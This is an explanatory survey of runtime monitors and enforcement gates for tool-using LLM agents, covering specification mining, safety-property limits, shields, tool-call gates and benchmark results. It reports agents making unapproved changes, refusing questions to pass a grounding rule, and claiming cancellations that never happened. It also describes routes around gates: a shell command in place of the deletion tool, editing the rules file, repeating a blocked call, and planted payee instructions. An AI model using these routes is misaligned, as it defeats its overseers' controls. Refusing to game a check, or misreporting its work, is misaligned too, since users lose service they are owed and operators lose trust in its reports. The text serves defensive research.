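When nobody has written a rule, software can look for one in records of a system's past behaviour. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodik and Larus, 2002) proposed this for ordinary programs because programmers were reluctant to write formal specifications. The proposed tool observes a program's executions and summarises frequent patterns as state machines, which an expert then corrects. In early tests, the tool found serious bugs.

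The method assumes that a working program has been debugged well enough for its usual behaviour to hint at the correct rules. *Specification Mining* calls this taking a "vote" on what programs commonly do. Suppose the file server's log contains 1,000 deletions, all made on weekdays and 990 of them made after an approval. A miner could propose that deletions need approval and that nobody may delete files at weekends. The second rule fits the log better, but only the first is company policy. *Specification Mining with Few False Positives*, by Le Goues and Weimer, puts the share of false positives among the rules proposed by earlier techniques at 90–99%, and presents a method that produces far fewer.

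The vote is less trustworthy for a learned component, because nobody has debugged its behaviour line by line. In the airline tasks that Yu and colleagues studied, about two thirds of the agent's changes broke the policy under the stricter reading. A miner using those runs could infer that changes don't need their own confirmation.

Learning rules from recorded runs also has a theoretical limit. Suppose every recorded run is *request*, *approve*, *delete*. The runs fit a rule that requires approval, but they also fit a rule that allows anything, and more runs of the same kind will never rule out the second. *Automata from Agent Traces* cites a 1967 result that, in general, no method can identify the intended set of traces from positive examples alone. A positive example here is any run that occurred, including a failed one. The extracted machines still capture a good deal about order, since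 they rejected at least 99.9% of real traces whose steps had been shuffled. But a single machine built from the runs of four language models on τ²-bench could replay the runs of all four, which suggests that it mostly describes the tools and tasks the models shared, not what they should have done with them.

Mined rules are therefore better used as suggestions for a person to review. An unusual sequence may point to a failure that nobody anticipated, and the reviewer can then decide whether to forbid that sequence. But a harmful behaviour that appears in most runs would not stand out.

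### How much a partial rule covers

Zhang and colleagues argue that it is worth checking the rules experts can state, and adding more over time, because a learned model only approximates such rules and remains unreliable where strict compliance matters. They accept that nobody can write a complete set of rules for an open domain. Critics of formal rules can point to the expert systems of the late twentieth century, whose hand-written rules coped badly with incomplete information and real-world complexity.

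In a test on school mathematics, twelve language models tried to solve 40 inequality problems, and RvLLM checked their reasoning against rules for three common types of mistake. The models gave 144 wrong answers in total.

| | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| all | 144 |
| due to a mistake that the rules covered | 61 |
| detected, with DeepSeek-V3 reading the solutions | 45 |
| detected, with Qwen 2.5 (32B) reading the solutions | 23 |

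The rules covered 42% of the wrong answers. RvLLM detected about three quarters of those with the better reader but little more than a third with the weaker one, so even where a partial rule applies, its reliability depends on the reader. The other 83 wrong answers lay outside the rules, so the absence of an alarm was poor evidence that a solution was correct.

The reply is strongest when the harm is a missing step. If a company requires approval for deletions, an unapproved deletion is a violation however well the agent did otherwise, and the monitor can report it without a general theory of good conduct. The reply is much weaker when the harm lies in the content of a step. An agent that gets a manager's approval by misdescribing a file satisfies the rule G(delete → O approve), even though it deletes something the manager wanted to keep.

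## Blocking an action before it takes effect

Detection only reports a violation, so by the time a monitor reports an unapproved deletion, the file is gone. Enforcement prevents or changes an action that would violate a specification. An engineer can turn the one-bit monitor into an enforcer by placing it between the agent and the file server, so that every deletion reaches it as a request. If nobody has approved anything yet, the monitor discards the request before it reaches the file server.

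Blocking a violation uses the same rule and memory as detecting one, but errors do more harm, because a false alarm stops legitimate work instead of taking a few minutes of someone's time. Enforcement also covers fewer rules, because a monitor can report some violations that it can't prevent.

### Halting a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered enforcers that observe a program's steps and have only one power, which is to terminate the program when its next step would break the rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections worked this way when he wrote in 2000. He proved that such an enforcer can enforce only safety properties. The argument rests on what the enforcer can know:

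- It observes one execution, so the rule must judge each execution separately. This excludes the confidentiality rule about `dismissals.doc`, which compares two executions.
- It doesn't know what the program will do next, and the program may stop at any time. It therefore can't allow a violation in the hope that a later step will repair it.
- If it rejects an execution, it must do so after finitely many steps.

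Every execution that the enforcer rejects must begin with a finite part that no continuation can make acceptable. A property is called a safety property when every execution that violates it begins this way.

One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The enforcer runs a small automaton alongside the program. The automaton starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. The "file read" state has no transition for *send*, so the enforcer terminates the program if it then tries to send a message.

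In another example, the only action a seller may take after a customer pays is to provide the service. An automaton can enforce this, but the seller can still take the money and do nothing. Schneider notes that a halting enforcer can't guarantee the service, because "every payment leads to service" has no bad prefixes, meaning that the service could still follow any finite sequence of events.

Blocking actions also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource. A monitor can detect a violation at second 61, but terminating the program doesn't keep time from passing. Similarly, if every request must be answered within 24 hours, a monitor can detect a missed deadline, but an enforcer can't prevent one by refusing actions and would have to produce the answer itself.

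### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* gave the enforcer two more powers. Its edit automaton can suppress an action that the program attempts and insert one that the program did not. The automaton's output must always obey the rule (soundness), and a sequence that already obeys the rule must come out unchanged (transparency). Without the second requirement, an enforcer that blocked everything would count as a success.

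Suppose every deletion must eventually be followed by an entry in an audit log, G(delete → F log), and one entry covers all the deletions before it. A halting enforcer can't enforce this rule. If it allows a deletion, the entry may never come, and if it halts the server, it may stop a run that was about to write the entry. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding back the deletion until the server is ready to write the entry.

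| The program attempts | The automaton carries out | Still held back |
|---|---|---|
| read | read | – |
| delete | nothing | delete |
| read | nothing | delete, read |
| log | delete, read, log | – |

In the meantime, the automaton responds to the program as if the deletion had happened. Databases similarly keep a transaction's changes provisional until the transaction is complete.

The method works for what Ligatti and his colleagues call renewal properties, for which an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, including the one about the audit log. But the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens is not. In Ligatti and his colleagues' example, a program opens resources 1 and 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, and so on. It eventually closes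 every resource, but after the first step at least one is always open, so the automaton could never safely release the actions. A small change to the audit rule, requiring a separate log entry for each deleted file, would create the same problem.

The bigger limitation is that an automaton can't hold back some actions. It can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it, because the recipient can't reply before receiving the email. It also can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have.

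Many of an LLM agent's most consequential actions are of this kind, such as sending emails, paying money and calling other companies' services. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses gates that must decide on each action before it irreversibly takes effect. His example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it also disrupts agents that would have confirmed. Ray proves that such gates can enforce only safety properties, and only those whose acceptable prefixes the gate can recognise with its memory, so Schneider's limit still applies to irreversible actions. Allowing the gate to replace an action with a different one doesn't add to the rules it can enforce.

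### Shields and the model they need

An enforcer can also refuse a bad step too late to prevent harm. If a car is heading for a cliff, the enforcer has to slow it down long before the edge. This matters in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward and may try dangerous ones along the way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed protecting the program with a shield, a component that engineers compute in advance from a safety rule and a model of the environment. The shield either gives the program a list of safe actions at each step or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

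One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the inlet valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second at all times. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner tries to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

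In the worst case, opening the valve adds 3 × 2 = 6 litres before the learner can close it again. The level must stay below 100 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve can lower the level by 3 × 1 = 3 litres before the learner can reopen it, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Between these limits, the learner can open or close the valve freely, provided it waits three seconds between changes.

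For more complicated rules, an algorithm finds such limits by treating the problem as a game. In the tank example, the environment sets the water flow and the controller sets the valve. The algorithm identifies which of the game's 602 states allow the controller to avoid a violation whatever the environment does, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to one of those states. Like the monitor in Simplex, it intervenes while a safe course is still available.

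The model may be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment can do. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, a tank at 93 litres could receive another 9 litres and overflow. When Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield, they count any departure from the model as a win for the controller, so the shield is not designed to handle that case.

Building the model has become easier in simulations. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a workflow that automatically generates the model for small grid worlds, such as one in which an agent must cross slippery ground beside lava. The workflow then computes the shield once, before training starts. This is possible because the grid world is a program with known rules.

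An agent acting on the open internet has no such model, because the model would have to cover every way in which a website, a company or the recipient of an email might respond. A model in which anything can happen would be accurate, but a shield computed from it would forbid every action that could conceivably lead to harm, including opening a web page.

A gate can enforce some rules without a model of the environment. Only the agent's own deletions can break G(delete → O approve), and refusing a deletion never breaks it. But whether a customer pays twice may depend on how the payment service handles a failed charge, which a gate on the agent can't control. Gates for LLM agents can therefore enforce rules about the agent's own calls more reliably than rules about what those calls cause.

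### Gates on tool calls

A tool-call gate intercepts a call after the model has proposed it and before the tool runs. According to *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, most runtime safeguards for agents that use tools act at this point. An early example is the rule language of Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may also know other people called Bob. This rule makes the agent ask before it pays anyone outside the family:

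```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have a language model re-examine the plan. The last option is the least reliable if the same model proposed the transfer, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again.

In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, stopped all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and kept self-driving cars within the law in every scenario. Each check took milliseconds. The results were weaker when OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules. For the household robots, about 96% of the actions o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Its rules for the cars kept them within the law in five of eight scenarios.

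AgentSpec's conditions describe the current situation, so a developer who wanted to require an approval that nobody has withdrawn would have to write a condition that tracks the history itself. Other gates include the history in their rules. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces the written instructions that come with an agent's skills, such as "validate before consumption". It records which data each call produced and used, so it can apply that instruction to a particular item. Validating one file then doesn't permit the agent to use another, just as approving `budget.xls` should not permit the deletion of `payroll.xls`.

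*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) moves the check even earlier, to while the model is generating the call. Its system, Agent-C, has a rule language with terms such as "before", "after", "for all" and "exists". Agent-C keeps a trace of the inputs and outputs of past calls and the state of the tools, and an SMT solver checks whether the new call would violate a rule. If it would, Agent-C backtracks and the model generates something else. The agent therefore never receives a refusal, but the developer needs control over how the model generates text.

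Agent-C achieved 100% conformance with the tool-usage policies of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, but that figure covers only the rules that someone had written in Agent-C's language. A gate that checks every call against a set of rules should score 100% on them, so the result is evidence that the gate works as designed, not that the rules express what the company meant or that customers got the right flight. Even with their compiled rules in force, Yu and colleagues still found violations when they checked the agent's calls against a separate, hand-written set.

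### Attempts and effects

A blocked call is awkward for a monitor to handle because the agent attempted an action that never took effect. Suppose an agent may transfer at most €500 a day to any one recipient (Ray also uses this kind of limit as an example), and it attempts four transfers to the same person.

| Attempt | Total if the gate counts attempts | Decision | Total if the gate counts completed transfers | Decision |
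|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | 200 | allow | 200 | allow |
| €250 | 450 | allow | 450 | allow |
| €100 | 550 | block | 450 | block |
| €50 | 600 | block | 500 | allow |

The last transfer is within the limit because the third never took place, but a gate that counts attempts blocks it anyway. This problem is more serious for the deletion rule. In the three-valued semantics, a "violated" verdict is permanent, so a monitor that treats a blocked deletion as a deletion reports a violation for the rest of the run, even after an approval arrives.

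Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, addresses this problem with AgenticRV, an architecture that separates observation from control and whose records distinguish rejected attempts from completed effects. Adapters placed where an agent calls a tool or delegates work emit events in a common format. Each monitor receives only the events relevant to its own rule, and different monitors can use different logics. A decision policy uses their verdicts to choose a response that the adapter can carry out. For instance, an adapter that only reads a log could raise an alarm but not block an action.

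AgenticRV's Python implementation works with LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and with the protocols MCP, which connects models to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. AgentSpec similarly plugs into the LangChain framework. Both are research tools that developers can add to an agent. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes the defences that already come with agents as rule-based and mostly simpler than these tools, with many checking one call or one prompt at a time.

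Ferrando also formalises when a monitor's observations are sufficient for its decisions. A gate on the file server that receives only approvals and deletions doesn't observe enough if the user can withdraw an approval in the chat. It can't distinguish *approve*, *delete* from *approve*, *withdraw*, *delete*, so it has to treat both deletions alike, although it should allow the first and block the second. The gate needs a second source of events, and a better formula wouldn't help.

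Ferrando's proof that blocking prevents unsafe effects depends on assumptions about what the monitors observe and how developers deploy them. Schneider earlier listed the basic assumptions behind any such enforcer, and an LLM agent can undermine each of them.

| Assumption | How it could fail with an agent |
|---|---|
| the enforcer receives every relevant action | the agent deletes a file with a shell command instead of the deletion tool |
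| the events match what really happens | another process replaces the approved file between the check and the deletion |
| the enforcer can stop the action | an earlier call has already scheduled the deletion on an outside server |
| the program can't alter the enforcer | a coding agent has permission to edit the file that contains the rules |

Schneider considered it especially laborious to define *send* for a rule such as "no sending after reading a file". The definition has to include every way a program can send a message, and there may be many, some of them well hidden. An agent that can write and run its own code has even more ways to send one.

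### Measuring what a gate does to an agent

A gate also changes what the agent does next. If a gate blocks an email, the agent may give up, ask the user, or post the same text somewhere else. Ray proves that error rates from runs recorded without a gate are therefore not enough, in general, to determine how well a gate will balance safety against useful work. Some rules also depend on a recogniser that can make mistakes, for example when deciding whether an email contains personal data. Calibration can limit how many violations the recogniser misses, but sometimes only by making the gate block everything.

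Agents therefore need to be run with the gate switched on. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) did this with seven language models. Its rule language adapts Declare to tool calls and adds variables, so a rule can apply to every file an agent has opened. The same specification can score a finished run, block calls during a run, or serve as a reward in training. A rule such as G(search → F cite), which requires a citation after every search, has no bad prefix, so AgentLTL checks it only at the end of the run.

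The compliance score is the weighted share of constraints that a run satisfies:

C = 1 − (weight of violated constraints) / (weight of all constraints).

Constraints fall into six layers. The table gives the weight of a constraint in each layer and the range of pass rates for the seven models without a gate.

| Layer | Weight | Pass rates without a gate |
|---|---|---|
| choosing the right branch | 2.0 | 65–100% |
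| arguments taken from the prompt | 1.5 | 74–100% |
| order of the whole sequence | 4.0 | 11–69% |
| order of pairs of calls | 3.0 | 14–81% |
| number of calls | 3.0 | 86–98% |
| exact arguments, including computed ones | 1.0 | 68–100% |

Suppose a procedure has one constraint in each layer, with a total weight of 14.5. An agent that makes all the right calls but swaps two of them violates both order constraints, which together weigh 7.0, so its score is 1 − 7/14.5 ≈ 0.52. Elkoussy and Perez chose the weights and acknowledge that this choice strongly affects the score. However, every model did worst on the layer for the order of the whole sequence, a finding that doesn't depend on the weights.

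The benchmark has 12 kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, which require 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools have neutral names and perform simple arithmetic. Each model did 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline, nothing intervened. Under "block-and-warn", the gate blocked a violating call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Under "soft-block", the gate ended the run after three violations of the same constraint. In the table, "accuracy" is the share of runs with the correct final answer.

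| Model | Compliance: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Accuracy: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9% | 96.1% | 87.7% | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
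| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9% | 89.6% | 93.7% | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5% | 82.3% | 73.9% | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 72.4% | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Accuracy fell for five of the seven in Elkoussy and Perez's figures, although they write that it improved for most. Average accuracy rose by about two percentage points, entirely because of large gains by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In their table, soft-blocking is the worst setting for three models by compliance and for five by accuracy, although they describe it as the worst for four.

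The results for the separate layers suggest that the problem was that the gate blocked harmless routes to the right answer. With block-and-warn, all seven models followed the order of the whole sequence more often, but six of them got the exact arguments right less often. The clearest case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which without a gate followed the prescribed order only 15% of the time but answered correctly 94% of the time. With the gate, it followed the order 66% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 71%. The tools have no side effects, so an agent can often reach the right answer by a different route, for example by making several calls at once that the procedure prescribes one after another.

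The order of steps can still matter. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a medical assistant that skips a required check for contraindications, which is a failure even if its recommendation happens to be right. But the benchmark provides no way to distinguish an order that protects someone from one that is merely customary, so a company that writes rules for a gate has to make that distinction itself.

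The gate intervened about 135,000 times, and agents repeated the blocked call unchanged in only 2.4% of cases. One model, Gemma-4-26B, accounted for most of the interventions. Letting a repeated call through is a sensible way to correct false alarms when the mistake is harmless, but it would also let an agent carry out a deletion without approval by making the same call twice.

### Answers without evidence

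Elkoussy and Perez also used AgentLTL to check where an agent's answers come from. They asked three models to find functions and classes in 16 public software repositories. The rule was that every file or function named in the answer must have appeared in something the agent read during the run.

Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B gave the right location about half the time, but none of those correct answers satisfied the rule. The models probably remembered the repositories from training, since accuracy across all three models fell from 52% for the most popular repositories to 24% for the least popular. Popularity may also correlate with size and complexity, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

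When a stricter prompt was used to limit the models to what they had read, more answers satisfied the rule, but most of the additional ones from the two larger models were refusals. A refusal counts as supported under the rule because it names no files the agent hasn't read. A gate built on this rule would block unsupported answers, but an agent could pass it by refusing every question.

### Training with the same rules

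The compliance score can also serve as a reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 simplified tasks. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correct answer, and a quarter from similarity to a reference run.

| Test | Compliance before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two kinds of procedure left out of training (39 tasks) | 62.8% | 80.3% | 7.7% | 46.2% |
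| familiar procedures with new tool names (39 tasks) | 64.7% | 77.2% | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| full benchmark (360 tasks) | 56.2% | 77.5% | 13.4% | 57.2% |

On the full benchmark, the model also needed only about 9 tool calls per run instead of 50. The gains on new procedures and new tool names suggest that it learned something general about following instructions in order. It is unclear how much of this is due to the temporal rules, because the other half of the reward also favoured correct runs. Training reduced accuracy on one kind of nested loop from 86% to 14%, although this was on only seven tasks.

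The trained model made fewer mistakes on its own and didn't have to recover from refusals, but its compliance averaged only 77.5%. A company that needs every deletion to have an approval would still need the gate.

### Stopping halfway

Blocking a call is harmless only if the agent can safely stop at that point. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move her to a later flight. The agent cancels her old booking and then tries to buy the new ticket, which costs more than the agent may spend without approval. The gate blocks the purchase. The agent has obeyed every rule, but the customer has no seat, and someone else may already have bought her old one.

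Schneider's seller example has the same weakness, because the seller can take the payment and then stop. A safety property can only forbid actions, so it can't require anyone to finish what they started. Ray's proofs also treat a blocked action as having no effect on the outside world. This is true of the action itself, but it leaves out how the interruption affects the rest of the task. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that stopping an agent in the middle of a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Their experiments couldn't measure this harm because they used arithmetic tools, which leave nothing half done.

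The airline could write a better rule, which forbids the agent to cancel a booking until it has reserved a replacement:

G(cancel → O reserve_replacement).

The gate would then block the cancellation instead of the purchase, and the customer would keep her seat. This rule is still a safety property, so a gate can enforce it, but someone has to work out which order of steps leaves the customer safe at every point. If no such order exists, the airline can have the agent submit all the steps for approval before it takes the first, provided the later steps are known in advance. If the price of the new ticket can change after the cancellation, the airline also needs a way to undo the cancellation or a person who can take over when the gate blocks a step.

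## Temporal monitors tested on recorded agent attacks

A gate does more harm the more often it interrupts an agent's harmless work. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026), Kekatos and colleagues measured how often temporal rules would do this. They replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, the monitor for rules with data and time limits. They didn't modify MonPoly, so their results test the rules and the logs, not a new algorithm.

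### Three collections of runs and five rules

The runs come from three public collections. AgentDojo gives an agent everyday tasks, such as handling email or paying bills, and plants an attacker's instructions in some of the data the agent reads. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted. STAC contains chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless but the whole chain does damage. R-Judge contains records of agents at work, each labeled as safe or unsafe based on the agent's behavior.

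The replay covers 22 models, but the detailed AgentDojo results are for runs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. These results are weak evidence about current agents, which may be vulnerable to different attacks and may do harmless tasks differently.

MonPoly requires events with a type and arguments, but a log contains calls to tools with many different names. Kekatos and colleagues used keywords to assign each call an event type. For example, a call to a tool named `send_money` can become the event transfer(p), where p is the payee.

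Keyword matching works well when developers choose descriptive names, but it can misclassify tools. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench has a tool called `transfer_to_human_agents`, which a search for "transfer" would classify as a payment. Another tool, `update_reservation_baggages`, can cost the customer $50 per bag, but no word in its name refers to money.

The five rules aren't specific to any task or company. They connect risky kinds of action to conditions on what happened earlier, such as an approval. A developer could therefore use them for a new agent without first writing down its procedures.

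Together, the five rules raised an alarm on 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC chains. They also raised one on 29.3% of benign runs, which a gate based on these rules would interrupt. As with SpecGuard, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

### Why the temporal operators added nothing

Consider a rule that every transfer needs an earlier approval, transfer → O approve. An AgentDojo run has one user turn, in which the user sets the task. The user doesn't speak again, and the agent has no tool for requesting approval, so the log never contains the event *approve*. "Once approve" is then false at every point, and the condition simplifies:

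transfer → O approve = transfer → false = ¬transfer.

The rule about order in effect banned transfers. Time limits failed for a similar reason, since these logs had no timestamps. MonPoly evaluated the formulas correctly, but a simple filter that flags risky actions would have raised the same alarms.

On such an incomplete log, "unknown" may be a better verdict than "violated". In a benign run, the user may have asked for the transfer in the first message, which most people would count as permission, but the monitor would still report a violation. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule cannot be decided from the log whenever a field it needs is missing from every step that could help decide it, however many other events the log contains.

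Temporal rules can detect violations when the trace contains the events they mention. Elkoussy and Perez found many ordering violations because their benchmark prescribes a procedure in which every step is a tool call.

### Where the payee came from

A record of where the agent found a payee's account number helped more than the temporal operators did. Suppose a user asks an agent to send €50 to account A. While doing so, the agent reads a list of past payments that also mentions account B, and it then sends €900 to account B. One way to write a rule about the origin of the payee is

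G ∀p (transfer(p) → O user_named(p)),

which means that the agent may pay only accounts that the user has named.

| n | Event | Rule that flags every transfer | Rule about the payee's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user names account A | – | – |
| 2 | agent reads a list that mentions account B | – | – |
| 3 | transfer of €50 to account A | alarm | – |
| 4 | transfer of €900 to account B | alarm | alarm |

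Kekatos and colleagues tested a single rule with and without information about the payee's origin. Without it, the rule detected 79.2% of attacks and fired on 44.0% of benign runs. With it, the rule detected 70.0% of attacks and fired on 24.0% of benign runs. Adding the origin reduced detections by about 12%, but it widened the gap between the two rates from 35.2 to 46.0 percentage points, so the rule separated attacks from benign runs better. These figures describe one rule, so they aren't comparable with the results for all five rules together.

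The rule can still raise false alarms. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the account number comes from the file, so the rule fires even though the agent did what the user wanted. The rule would also accept a harmful payment to an account that the user did name. Fixing the first problem would require knowing which files the user trusts for which purpose, and a generic rule doesn't include that information.

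There were few benign runs. All three percentages for benign runs are consistent with a set of 75, with alarms on 22 runs from the five rules together, and on 33 and 18 from the two versions of the single rule. If there were 75 runs, the true false-alarm rate for the five rules could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 40%.

### When the alarm comes and what it misses

The rules reacted to risky actions, so alarms came when those actions occurred, not before. Whether that is early enough depends on the action. If an agent copies a customer list and later emails it to a stranger, an alarm at the copying leaves time to intervene, but an alarm at the email is too late unless a gate holds the email back. The replay can't show how a gate would have performed, because the recordings contain no refused calls.

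The rules detected few of the unsafe runs in R-Judge, where the harm usually lies in the content of an action. For example, a user might ask an agent to email a meeting summary to a client, and the agent might include a colleague's medical details. The event is send(client) with or without the details, and the user asked for the email, so no rule about types, payees or approvals can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them would require a recogniser for medical details.

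### Approvals in τ-bench

To find out whether only these collections lacked approvals, Kekatos and colleagues searched for them in 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has a written policy to follow. The airline and retailer policies both require the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, *τ-bench*, 2024).

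| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |

In 1,039 (52.5%) of the τ-bench runs, the customer explicitly gave permission before the agent changed any data. Each time, the customer was replying to an agent message with no tool call, as one would expect if the agent had stopped to ask.

None of the 26 tools in τ-bench is an approval tool, so all these approvals are ordinary chat messages. A monitor that reads only tool calls would find no approval in any of the 1,039 runs and raise a false alarm on every one. If a recogniser detected approvals in the customer's messages, "once approve" would be true in some runs and false in others, so the temporal rule would no longer be just a ban.

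The agent changed data in about 1,756 runs (88.7%), so about 720 runs contain a change without clear permission beforehand. Some of these are probably violations, but in others the customer may have agreed in words the search didn't cover. The count also doesn't identify runs in which the customer agreed to one change and the agent made two.

τ-bench can't show how many attacks such a monitor would detect, because it contains no attacks. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that the most valuable new benchmark would combine conversations like those in τ-bench with AgentDojo's labels for attacks.

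Its own scores don't reveal missing approvals either. Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the correct one and check that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. They point out that an agent can therefore succeed even if it processes a return without asking for approval.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) estimated how often successful runs contain a problem of this kind. They ran τ-bench with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all newer than GPT-4o, and had GPT-5 judge the transcripts. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the successful runs contained a violation. Violations included ignoring a customer's preference or failing to answer a question, so these percentages are not rates of unapproved changes. They also depend on GPT-5's judgement, and GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as the other models'.

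### Explicit rules and model judges on the same runs

A language model that reads the whole run needs no typed events, so it might avoid the problems that limited the five rules. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) compared explicit rules with language-model judges of this kind on 400 runs of a simulated support desk. The desk's written procedure requires the agent, for example, to check that an order is eligible before refunding the customer. A script produced 100 correct runs, and Mohammadi made 300 faulty ones by inserting one fault into each, with 50 runs for each of six kinds of fault.

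| Monitor | Faulty runs detected | False alarms on 100 correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| eight explicit rules | 66.7% | 0 |
| 14B model, told to check every step | 85.7% | 0 |
| 14B model, shown only the request and the final reply | 61.3% | 33 |
| 8B model, told to check every step | 99.0% | 100 |

The rules detected every fault of four kinds and no faults of the other two. They caught all 50 refunds made without an eligibility check because the check is a tool call, so if it is missing from the trace, the agent skipped it. In AgentDojo's logs, by contrast, a missing approval did not mean that no approval had been given. The rules missed the use of a wrong but harmless tool and an invented promise in the reply to the customer, which no rule covered.

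When told to check each step, the larger model detected every wrong tool but only 9 of the 50 invented promises. In one run it went through all the steps, found them correct and accepted a reply in which the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription nobody had mentioned. Eight of the nine promises it detected used the same sentence.

The results for the other two judges show why detection rates mean little by themselves. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the final reply unchanged, so a judge that sees only the request and the reply gets the same text for the faulty and correct runs. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. The smaller model flagged nearly everything. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the alarm rate on matching correct runs from the detection rate. By the same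 reasoning, the rule about payees improved even though it detected fewer attacks.

Both results of zero false alarms are weaker than they look. The correct runs were constructed to obey the rules, so a monitor checking those rules could not raise a false alarm on them. For the model, zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its alarms would be genuine. Real faults may also be harder to detect than inserted ones. When Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk 60 times, simple checks found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. A judge told to check every step flagged only 6 of them, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 early stops he had inserted.

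Model judges can be especially poor at recognising approvals. *PROBE* tested the judge that checked four of its flight-booking policies, including the one on explicit confirmation. Two of the researchers labelled 208 of the judge's decisions and agreed with each other almost every time, but the judge matched them on only 39.6%. None of its reports of a missing confirmation was correct. When the researchers trained another model by rewarding it for finding violations, the number of reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302, and a check in ordinary code confirmed none of these reports.

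For policies about single actions, a list of tool calls extracted by fixed rules may be better to check than a language model's summary. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a language model check policies against different records of 300 τ-bench runs. For policies such as "do not cancel a reservation", the model was more accurate with the extracted list than with a summary by another language model. The comparison wasn't equal, because the summarising model's input left out the tool calls in half of the runs.

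*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, uses both methods. Fixed rules check the order of events, the agent's permissions and whether the details it submitted match those the customer confirmed. A language model checks requirements that depend on meaning. This division suits the evidence above, but because a run must pass both checks, a false alarm from either fails the run.

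### A record with twelve fields

Improving the rule doesn't help if nobody recorded the approval, so Kekatos and colleagues propose recording at least twelve fields for every event. The record for the €900 transfer to account B might look like this.

| Field | Possible value | What a monitor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 14:02:10 | check time limits |
| actor | payment agent | tell the agent's actions from the user's |
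| tool | `send_money` | identify the call |
| action | transfer | apply rules about payments |
| object | €900 | check limits on amounts |
| recipient | account B | compare payees |
| source | list of past payments | check where the payee came from |
| approval_id | none | look for a prior approval |
| session_id | 4471 | keep separate tasks apart |
| state_before | balance €2,000 | detect what the call changed |
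| state_after | balance €1,100 | detect what the call changed |
| trust_domain | outside the company | apply stricter rules to outsiders |

The field for approvals would keep the rule transfer → O approve from becoming a ban on transfers. If the software fills in the field whenever someone approves an action, an empty field is evidence that nobody did. In AgentDojo's logs, a missing approval was not evidence that nobody had approved the action.

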